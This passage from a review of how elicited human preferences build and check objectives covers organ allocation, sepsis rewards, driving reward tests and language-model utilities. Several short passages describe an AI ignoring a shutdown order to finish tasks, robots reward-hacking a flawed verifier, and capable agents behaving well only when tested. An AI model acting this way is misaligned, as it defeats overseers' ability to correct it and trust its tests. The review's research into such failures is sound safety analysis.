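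The main weakness of the evaluation is that it scores the optimised policy with the same elicited utility function the policy was trained to maximise. The policy should score well whether or not that function describes what people want. An easy independent check would be to have new respondents, preferably including transplant clinicians and patients, choose between the outcome profiles in the table without knowing which policy produced each one. If most of them preferred the optimised policy's profile to the greedy rule's, that would be evidence that the utility function reflects real preferences.

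The life-year figures may also be too high. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulator uses a statistical model fitted to past transplants and waiting times. If a policy picks patients using the same predictions, it will tend to pick those whose gains the model overestimates, and the simulated gains will include the overestimate. That could explain part of the jump from 4.53 to about 10 life years. The test also covers only nine months of one year, a short period for judging a difference of 0.011.

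### Software configuration with assumed utilities

The running-time theorem has led to a working optimiser, but nobody elicited the utility function it uses. Programs that solve hard problems often have dozens of adjustable settings, and a full set of choices is called a configuration. Algorithm configuration is the search for the configuration that performs best on a given type of problem, usually the one with the lowest mean running time. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) introduced a procedure that maximises expected utility instead.

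Their procedure, Utilitarian Procrastination, begins by running every configuration with a very short time limit κ. From these runs it calculates a range for each configuration's expected utility:

upper bound = Û + (1 − u(κ))·α

lower bound = Û − α − u(κ)·(1 − F).

Û is the average utility when each unfinished run counts as if it had finished at the limit, F is the share of runs that finished, and α is the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. The last term in the lower bound covers the possibility that the unfinished runs would never have ended.

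Suppose utility falls linearly from 1 at 0 minutes to 0 at 60 minutes, and the time limit is 20 minutes, where utility is 0.67. Configuration A has an average utility of 0.85 and finishes 95% of its runs, and configuration B has an average utility of 0.75. With a sampling error of 0.02, A's lower bound is 0.85 − 0.02 − 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.80, and B's upper bound is 0.75 + 0.33 × 0.02 = 0.76. Because A's lower bound is above B's upper bound, the procedure can discard B without finding out how long the unfinished runs would have taken. If unfinished runs become the main source of uncertainty about a configuration, the procedure doubles that configuration's time limit.

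Graham and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the procedure returns a configuration whose expected utility is within ε of the best, where

ε = 3·√( ln(11·n·m⁴/δ) / (2m) )

for n configurations and m runs of each one still in contention. They also prove that the number of runs exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is still expensive. For 100 configurations and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 22,000 runs of each remaining configuration to get ε down to 0.1. Clearly inferior configurations drop out much earlier.

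The 2023 experiments compared Utilitarian Procrastination only with a simple procedure that runs every configuration the same number of times with a fixed time limit. On three sets of recorded running times, Utilitarian Procrastination was much faster when the simple procedure's limit was badly chosen, but the simple procedure was hard to beat when its limit was right.

*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) improved COUP, a successor that can search an unlimited number of configurations. COUP adds a new configuration when untested ones seem to offer more room for improvement than further runs of the existing ones. It chooses half of the new configurations using a statistical model trained on past runs and draws the other half at random.

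The random half allows a second guarantee, which limits the probability that a randomly drawn configuration would beat the best one tested. For example, if COUP has tried 100 random configurations, there is a 1% chance that none of them is in the best 4.5%. Suggestions from the model can improve the result, but they don't count towards this guarantee because they aren't random.

Graham and colleagues compared COUP with SMAC, a widely used heuristic configuration method with no guarantees. They tested both on 80 combinations of four solvers and 20 sets of logical problems, with 96 hours of training for each. Their results were within 10% of each other in 71 cases. SMAC was more than 10% better in five cases, and COUP was in four. So COUP seems to provide its guarantees with little loss in performance, although for some combinations the guarantees were still weak after 96 hours.

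The utility in this comparison was 1 for running times up to a millisecond, fell by about 0.05 with each doubling after that, and reached 0 at an hour. Graham and colleagues chose it because it suits running times of very different sizes, not because any user had described such preferences. They also stopped validation runs after 60 seconds, when the utility of an answer is still 0.27. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about problems that take between a minute and an hour, where a patient user would still value an answer.

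Graham and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know their exact utility function, and use the 2023 SAT Competition to show how much of it a user needs to know. If one solver has solved at least as many problems as another by every point in time, it is at least as good under any utility that never rises with running time. The winner beat two solvers this way, those ranked 8th and 16th. It also beat the 21st-ranked solver for anyone who doesn't care about differences below about ten seconds.

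For other pairs, the ranking depends on the utility function. The competition counted an unfinished run as twice the 5,000-second time limit. If the multiple stays at two but the time limit changes, the winner is best for limits above about 1,000 seconds, and the fourth-ranked solver is best for most shorter ones. If the limit stays at 5,000 seconds, the winner remains first whatever the multiple. A user who doesn't know whether she will have more than 1,000 seconds may prefer the fourth-ranked solver, because its utility is never far below the best, whereas the winner's can be.

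This analysis can shorten elicitation considerably. An interviewer who has the running-time data can ask whether the user will usually have more or less than 1,000 seconds, instead of eliciting the whole utility function. Transplant researchers could similarly simulate several policies first, then ask about the tradeoffs that distinguish them. But this works only for a fixed list of options, since a new solver or policy could make other parts of the utility function matter.

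### Preferences inferred from hospital records

Elicitation takes up experts' time, so some researchers look for preferences in text that experts have already written. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must repeatedly decide how much fluid and how much blood pressure-raising medication to give. Systems that learn to make these decisions often receive a reward only for survival. Tan, Chan and colleagues wanted a reward that also reflects how well patients recover (*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, 2026).

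They used discharge summaries from intensive care patients at a US hospital. The language model GPT-OSS-120B read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

- 1: death after rapid and possibly preventable deterioration
- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible illness
- 3: survival with severe unresolved complications
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

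Tan and colleagues treated the higher-scoring of any two courses as preferred. They fitted a reward function to pairs of courses, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores and to summaries with more information about sepsis. They trained a treatment policy on 80% of the records from 25,370 intensive care stays and kept the rest for testing.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Their agreement with the language model was almost as high as their agreement with each other (0.910 and 0.917 on a measure where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the model applied the scale as a clinician would. But the researchers wrote the scale, and it contains the main value judgements. It ranks every survivor, even one who is close to death with little hope of recovery, above every patient who died. Some patients and doctors would disagree with that order, and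 nobody asked the three clinicians whether they accepted it.

The method also treats the scores as quantities. The two-point gap between a preventable death and survival with severe complications counts the same as the two-point gap between severe complications and a good recovery. A few standard gambles with clinicians could have tested whether those gaps are equal in value.

The conversion into rewards introduces another distortion. To keep training stable, Tan and colleagues compress each step's reward with the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at high and low values. This preserves the order of single steps but not necessarily of whole courses. Suppose one course has step rewards of 3 and 0 and another has 1 and 1. The first has the higher total, 3 to 2. After compression without any rescaling, the totals are 1.00 and 1.52, so the second is higher.

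Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' actual decisions differed from the resulting policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the difference was larger. Nobody has treated patients with the policy. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for policies trained on the usual rewards. The same increase was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, compared with about 65% for the policy trained on survival alone. The associations were weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but the policies ranked in the same order.

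These are associations, as Tan and colleagues emphasise, and there are plausible explanations other than a better policy. Doctors give more treatment to patients who look worse, including in ways the records don't show. If the policy recommends little treatment for such a patient, the doctor's decision will differ from it and the patient will tend to do badly. The same problem affects the finding that patients received more fluid and drugs when doctors departed from the policy. The policy favours light treatment for less severe cases, so departing from it there mostly means treating more heavily.

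### Preferences inferred from a questionnaire

The sepsis reward is the same for every patient, but patients want different things. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a college student with epilepsy who lives in a city. He may accept a higher risk of seizures, and so give up driving, to avoid a stronger drug's effects on his thinking. After moving to the suburbs, he may need to drive and so prefer the stronger drug.

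In their method, patients fill in a questionnaire before each stage of treatment. They might rate how far they agree with certain statements or how important certain activities are to them. A statistical model infers a hidden preference H from the answers, and the utility of a treatment is

U = Φ(H)·F + (1 − Φ(H))·S,

where F is the treatment's efficacy, S is its toxicity score (scaled so that higher is better) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns H into a weight between 0 and 1. The method then works backwards from the last stage and builds a decision tree for each one, using the patient's medical history and questionnaire answers.

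Suppose a strong drug scores 0.8 on efficacy and 0.4 on toxicity, and a mild drug scores 0.6 and 0.7. A patient with H = 0 gives both features a weight of 0.5, so the mild drug is better for her, with a total of 0.65 against 0.60 for the strong drug. A patient with H = 1 gives efficacy a weight of 0.84 and toxicity 0.16, so she should take the strong drug, which totals 0.74 against 0.62 for the mild one.

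The weak point is converting questionnaire answers into a weight. Someone who strongly agrees that side effects worry her probably cares more about toxicity than someone who disagrees. But neither has said how much efficacy she would give up to avoid side effects, so that figure has to come from the formula. Models of this type usually set the average patient's H to 0, which would mean she gives both outcomes equal weight, whatever scales the researchers had chosen for them. One or two tradeoff questions per patient would fix this by linking the questionnaire score to how much efficacy patients would give up to avoid side effects.

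Zhong and Wang tested their method on simulated patients. Such tests can show whether the method recovers a preference that follows the assumed model, but not whether real patients would be happier with the treatments it recommends.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who answered, and over what | Form of the utility | Optimiser | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart transplants (Zilberstein and colleagues) | 26 people from academic communities compared system-wide outcome profiles | Weighted sum of six features | Neural network that imitates the best allocation in hindsight | Ten further choices per person tested the weights, but the policy's score was the elicited utility itself |
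| Utilitarian Procrastination (Graham and colleagues, 2023) | Nobody; the researchers assumed the utility | Falling curve over running time | Trial runs that eliminate weak configurations | Comparison with a simple baseline, using the assumed utility |
| Improved COUP (Graham and colleagues, 2025) | Nobody; the researchers assumed the utility | Logarithmic curve over running time | Trial runs, with a model that suggests new configurations | Comparison with SMAC, using the assumed utility |
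| Sepsis (Tan and colleagues) | Nobody stated a preference; a language model scored discharge summaries on the researchers' scale, and three clinicians scored 150 | Sum of learned rewards for each step of treatment | Reinforcement learning from past records | Associations with patient outcomes in two hospitals' records |
| Patient preferences (Zhong and Wang) | Simulated patients answered a questionnaire about their values | Weighted sum of efficacy and toxicity | Decision trees built backwards from the last stage | None outside the simulations |

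## How can elicited preferences check an objective that already exists?

Engineers often already have a reward function and only want to check whether it is good. They can ask people a few questions about outcomes and compare the answers with how the reward function ranks the same outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed two such tests for self-driving cars, among the eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

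### Two tests for a driving reward

The tests use three trajectories, in which the car stays parked, drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or completes the trip. The first test adds up the rewards along each trajectory and checks whether the totals, called returns, match the order people would choose. In particular, staying parked should have a higher return than crashing.

A reward function can pass this test and still treat a crash far too lightly. The second test therefore finds the crash risk at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. It is the standard gamble with the reward function's returns in place of an expert's answers. If G is the return and p is the probability of completing the trip, the indifference point is the p that solves

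G(parked) = p·G(completed) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a crash −10 and staying parked 0. Then 0 = p − 10(1 − p), so p = 10/11, or ten completed trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance that can be compared with human driving records:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length,

where the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. For a 10 km trip, this gives (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105 km. Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 200 km is better than one that never leaves the garage.

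The designers would need a crash penalty of about 200 to raise the figure to 2,000 km per collision. If trips were 1 km long, the original penalty of 10 would give only 10.5 km per collision. The designers therefore can't judge a crash penalty without knowing how long the trips are.

The test should use the rewards that the algorithm actually receives. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about clipping, in which the training code limits rewards to a fixed range. A designer may set a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the figure for a 10 km trip falls to 15 km per collision.

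### How published reward functions did

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those ranked the crash above staying parked. The table shows two of the seven, followed by the two that passed the first test.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Km per collision at indifference |
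|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None, because even a certain crash beats parking |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | None, for the same reason |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |

The CARLA reward gives one point for each metre of progress. A crash that destroys the car costs 0.00002 points, plus 2 for leaving the lane, so it hardly reduces the 500 points for the first half of the trip. In the second row, the problem is the parked car, which loses points every second for being slower than the desired speed. (For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, but their formula gives −2,342, which also matches their indifference point.)

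None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest, the one for crowds, ranked driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a teenager. This implies that their estimate is about 2,000 km per collision. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be off by a factor of more than 2,000 to change the result.

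To calculate the returns, Knox and colleagues also assumed a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would not fix the CARLA reward, because at a typical factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for only 5% of its size. A fairer objection is that one of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

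In all seven cases a completed trip had the highest return, so a car that can drive well should complete its trips rather than crash, even if its objective fails the first test. The flaw matters when the car can't be sure of arriving, for example in a snowstorm, when a sensible driver would stay at home.

Designers may have missed these flaws because of how they choose rewards. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. This reveals problems in what the car does during training, but not in how the reward ranks other behavior.

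Preference tests can also compare whole outcome distributions. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of the route it completes. One policy always stops halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, so the reward ranks them equally, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the second policy.

### Would realistic penalties stop the car from learning?

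One argument for lenient crash penalties is that a driving policy crashes often early in training. If the penalty for a crash is 200 and the reward for a completed trip is 1, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time has an expected return of 0.95 − 0.05 × 200 = −9.05. Staying parked returns 0, so the algorithm may correctly learn not to move and then never get the practice it needs to improve. With a penalty of 10, the same policy has an expected return of 0.45, which is better than staying parked, so the algorithm keeps driving.

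Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty that best encourages practice depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the reward function should describe the task. A penalty that suits a beginner will be too lenient once the car improves. They suggest choosing the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the policy improves. Engineers could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

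The reply is convincing about what the final objective should be, but Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that such training succeeds. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) offers some encouragement. In dense simulated traffic, cars trained with its full risk-aware reward had a collision rate of 38.8%, compared with about 62% for two simpler versions. They drove at similar speeds, so the stronger safety terms evidently didn't make them stop, but their collision rate is still very far from human standards.

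### From pass or fail to a score

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards besides the eight checks, and judged them hard to apply by hand, especially the search for loopholes that reward bad behaviour. The two tests above are easier because they need only the returns of a few trajectories. They still seem relevant. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms, along with collisions and speed. Knox and colleagues had criticised rewards for staying near the lane centre because such rewards describe how to drive instead of what the drive should achieve.

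Engineers can automate part of the search. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward rules as a small state machine and uses software to look for violations in a model of the car, such as a case where another reward makes up for a loss of safety. Designers can use any counterexample to see what to fix before training starts. But this check requires safety to take strict priority over progress. Taken literally, that leaves no indifference point, because no chance of arriving could justify any chance of a crash.

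*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparisons into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the objective ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The objective and the person agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The score counts every disagreement equally, so it would be the same if the only disagreement were over two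 almost identical drives. Designers should therefore look at the individual pairs as well as the score.

To test the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for a simple game. They chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The reference ranking of 12 trajectories came from the game's own measure of success, so the experiment shows that the coefficient helps when the preferences behind it are right.

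In a second study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the score, and in 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. This worked at least as well as the usual method on three simulated tasks. Designers who train on the score need to hold back some comparisons, because the ones used in training can't serve as an independent check.

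It is unclear how many comparisons a reliable score requires. In the 2025 study, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to do comfortably better than chance at predicting which trained racing agents would be preferred. The two results are closer than they look, since ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from one narrow region can hide disagreement elsewhere, and they recommend sampling from agents trained on different rewards.

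Both user studies compared single trajectories, although the coefficient can also handle gambles. Their scores therefore measure whether an objective ranks trajectories as people do, but not whether it matches people's attitudes to risk.

### Putting gambles to a learned reward model

Reward models learned from human choices need these tests at least as much, because nobody chose their numbers directly. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility, and they propose their checks as a partial substitute. A learned model gives a score to any outcome, so its indifference point is

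p = (score of sure outcome − score of bad outcome) / (score of good outcome − score of bad outcome).

The risk test is especially important because engineers usually fit these models' scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the choice formula from the life-satisfaction survey, with total scores in place of utilities and σ set to 1. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one option over the other, which can differ greatly from how much better they think it is.

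Suppose a reward model for a chat assistant scores a helpful answer 2, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the helpful answer over the refusal 88% of the time, and the refusal over the harmful answer 99.8% of the time. The scores rank the three responses correctly, but they also make a refusal equal in value to a 75% chance of the helpful answer and a 25% chance of the harmful one. Training on the average score therefore favours answering over refusing whenever the risk of harm is below 25%.

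An expert who accepts at most a 1% risk would need the harmful answer to score −198. Choices between certain answers can hardly distinguish −198 from −6, because the two scores predict different choices in only about one comparison in 400. A single gamble can distinguish them easily. The interviewer shows the expert the three replies and asks whether she would rather have the refusal for certain, or a 90% chance of the helpful answer and a 10% chance of the harmful one.

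For chat assistants, however, the gamble tests only part of what matters. The "reward function" learned from human feedback on language models scores a piece of text, while an elicited utility scores what happens to people as a result. Knox points out that the learned function is therefore not a reward function in the usual sense.

### Distances between reward functions

If the designers have a complete reference reward, they can compare whole reward functions instead of a few outcomes. EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2024) measure the distance between two reward functions. Both first remove differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as a change of scale, and then summarise the remaining disagreement in one number.

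One difference they remove is potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning. Engineers assign a number Φ to every state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long trajectory, these additions cancel except for the Φ of the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping also leaves their coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Under the same condition, indifference points stay the same because every return shifts by the same amount. Shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories that start in different states, such as one car starting in a garage and another on a motorway.

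The drawback of the distances is that they require a ground-truth reward, which designers usually don't have. Muslimani and colleagues rejected them for reward design for this reason. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) could score its learned rewards on 500 trajectories because the researchers had simulated the human preferences with a known reward function.

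A fully elicited utility could fill this gap if engineers can convert it into a reward, which is easy for a linear utility. Any error in the elicitation would then carry over into the distance. A spot check needs only a few answers and can focus on the rare disaster that matters most, whereas a distance depends on how heavily the researchers weight such cases. But a spot check can miss any disagreement that nobody thought to ask about. Using both seems sensible when a reference exists.

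### Fitting a utility to a language model's choices

A language model may have no reward function that outsiders can inspect, but it can answer elicitation questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 descriptions form nearly 125,000 possible pairs, and the researchers' default rule selects about 9,000 of them. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

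They then fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. More capable models generally gave more consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. The larger models' choices about delay fitted a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one, which assumes a constant discount rate.

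Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent value systems. Their results show that the models' answers are far from random, but a model that had only learned which outcomes people usually describe as good would also answer consistently. The link between these answers and the models' behaviour is weaker. In open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B picked its highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time, although larger models did so more often.

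The answers may also be unstable. A model that always answers "A" looks indifferent when its answers are averaged over both orders, even though its choice depends on the layout. The forced choice also doesn't let a model rate two outcomes as equally good. These problems matter for the most striking finding, that the fitted utilities are higher for lives in some countries than in others. The same models deny such a ranking when asked directly. The indirect questions may have revealed something the direct answers hide, or the two formats may produce different answers, as different wordings did in the choice between surgery and radiotherapy. Mazeika and colleagues report robustness checks, but the finding would be stronger if it also held in a format that allowed ties. They tested older models, so their figures may not describe the models of 2026.

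To compare a model with people, the researchers simulated a citizen assembly in which language models played citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. The majority choice on each question became the reference. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority on 73.2% of test questions, and on 90.6% after the researchers fine-tuned it on the assembly's answers. This shows that training can move a model's stated choices towards a target, but because no citizens took part, it doesn't show that the target is what citizens want. A real panel could answer the same questions, along with some gambles to test attitudes to risk.

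### What a passed check leaves open

Although failing a test proves that the objective conflicts with the respondents' preferences, passing proves only that the two agree on the outcomes tested. A driving reward may have the right indifference point for crashes but no penalty for running red lights or frightening passengers, and the test would not detect this because its three trajectories don't differ in those respects. The elicited answers may also be wrong.

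Optimisation makes the untested outcomes more important, because a search for high scores tends to find outcomes that are scored wrongly. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that generate several candidate actions and carry out the one that an automatic verifier scores highest. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. In one group of tasks involving human safety, which they chose because it shows the effect strongly, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. With a perfect verifier, the same increase improved safe completion across all the cases from 43.8% to 49.8%. Designers should therefore repeat the preference tests on outcomes that the optimised system produces.

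Even a perfect objective doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Knox uses the term outer alignment for giving the optimiser the right problem, whether or not its solution is right. Suppose engineers correctly reward a robot for reaching a charging station, but the station is in the north corner of every training room. The robot may learn to go to the north corner instead. It would then go to the wrong place if someone moved the station, even though the reward function would pass every test in this section.

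Engineers can also apply the elicited preferences directly to the system's behaviour. If the expert's limit is one collision per 2,000 km, the trained car has to meet it on the road or in a realistic simulator. The car would need to drive about 6,000 km without a collision for the engineers to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, assuming conditions stay the same.

That assumption is hardest to defend for very capable systems. Knox's slides quote a warning that no test can be guaranteed to be both safe and valid for sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward. A test that keeps such a system from doing harm has to differ from real use, and if the system can detect the difference, it may behave well only during the test.

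## What if the elicited utility is wrong?

An expert's answers can mislead even when the interviewer uses a good question format and an efficient algorithm. She may answer differently next week, or have no settled preference to report. The patients affected by decisions based on her utility function may disagree with her. The interviewer may also leave out a feature she would have cared about.

### Answers that change from day to day

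Most preference surveys ask each question only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 112 people recruited for two studies, 71 gave at least half of the requested answers.

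In one of the harder pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Respondents chose A 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that favoured the patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 respondents never changed an answer.

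Given how much respondents varied, a stability of 86% means that two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the hard pair above would conflict about one time in five. Prediction errors were about as common in the heart transplant survey, so instability could explain many of them, although that survey's validation questions used random profiles and were probably easier on average.

Answers were least stable when a respondent's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because respondents took longer on the hard pair when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). This instability is awkward for elicitation. Cutting-plane methods deliberately construct pairs that the expert should find almost equally good, because the analyst learns most from those answers.

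*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, respondents changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers trained a separate neural network to predict each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people with both stable. For the unstable group, errors also grew with time since training in three of four tests.

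The usual remedy is to fit the utility with a model that allows for mistakes, as Bayesian methods do. If an expert gives her considered answer 86% of the time, an answer that favours one set of weights over another multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 0.86/0.14, or about six, and later answers can reverse the effect. Repeating a question also helps, because the majority of three answers is right 95% of the time and the majority of five 98%, if the mistakes are independent and her underlying preference stays the same.

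That last condition fails if she is changing her mind. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied more and more on their most important feature over the sessions. This may have been fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or a considered view taking shape, which the developer should follow. Developers can give recent answers more weight or treat the variation as noise, but people's choices alone don't show which is right.

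An expert who chooses A in the first three sessions and B in the last three has probably changed her mind, while one who alternates is probably unsure. Telling these patterns apart takes many repetitions. Showing the expert her conflicting answers and asking for her reasons is quicker, and it lets her correct her answers.

The respondents in both projects were laypeople with nothing at stake, and they chose between individual patients rather than outcome distributions. Transplant doctors might answer more consistently, or they might be just as inconsistent when judging unfamiliar system-wide figures. Until someone tests them, designers should ask respondents at least the hardest questions again on another day.

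### Experts who are undecided

An expert's answers may also vary because she doesn't prefer either option. She may find them equally good, or she may be unable to rank them, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition. A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. Suppose she can't choose between a fast policy and a safe one. If she finds them equally good, she should choose the fast policy once it is made a day faster. If she still can't choose, her preferences are incomplete.

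*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents such a person with several utilities. When these rank two options in opposite orders, she finds the options incomparable, but a forced choice hides this. Suppose one of her utilities measures speed and another safety, and a fast policy scores 0.4 higher than a slow one on speed and 0.3 lower on safety. If the interviewer insists on an answer, she may improvise a weight for speed and give safety the remainder. If her weight for speed is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, she chooses the fast policy whenever the weight exceeds 0.43, which happens 76% of the time.

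Now suppose two policies differ only in speed, by 0.1. The average gap is 0.05, as it was for the first pair, but she will choose the faster policy every time. An analyst who sees only her choices will conclude that she makes mistakes about the first pair. Benavoli and colleagues prove that improvised weights generally produce this pattern, and that the apparent noise grows with the conflict between the utilities. Even a "too close to call" button doesn't fully solve the problem, because a respondent may press it either for a near tie or for a choice she can't make.

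Mistaking indecision for error can also lead a system to stop consulting people. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that can carry out a new plan, keep to the current one, or let the person decide. Suppose the robot is certain the new plan is worth 0.6 to her and the current one 0.5. If she picks the better plan 80% of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.58 on average, less than the 0.6 from carrying out the new plan, so a robot that maximises her utility will act without asking. But if the robot thinks the new plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, acting alone is worth 0.5 on average and letting her decide is worth 0.65. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend that systems track their uncertainty and that interviewers accept "incomparable" as an answer.

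They also argue for non-Archimedean utilities, in which one value outranks another no matter how much of the other is at stake. In their example, a robot is told to shut down. If obeying is worth 10 points and each completed task is worth 1, the robot will ignore the instruction whenever doing so lets it complete at least eleven tasks. Giving more points for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. A lexicographic utility solves this by comparing options on obedience first and using the tasks only to break ties. It violates the continuity condition, as does an expert who refuses to break a promise at any odds.

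Strict priority suits a clear instruction whose consequences engineers can prepare for, but it works badly for uncertain harms. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot putting "do not kill" above everything else might never drive, because every journey has some chance of killing someone. A large but finite penalty therefore seems more workable when disaster is only a possibility.

When someone can't rank two options, it seems best to record her indecision during the interview and settle it afterwards with an explicit rule that others can examine. One argument for requiring a complete ranking instead is that somebody has to choose, since the heart will go to one patient or another. But having to choose doesn't create a preference. Another argument is that incomplete preferences can lead to a bad sequence of choices. Someone undecided between policies A and B might trade A for B, and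 later trade B for a slightly worse version of A, without ever accepting something she ranks below what she has. A complete and transitive ranking prevents this, but so does refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up.

The choice of rule matters. Suppose the expert's answers leave two utilities, one that stresses speed and one that stresses safety.

| Policy | Utility that stresses speed | Utility that stresses safety | Average | Worst case |
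|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

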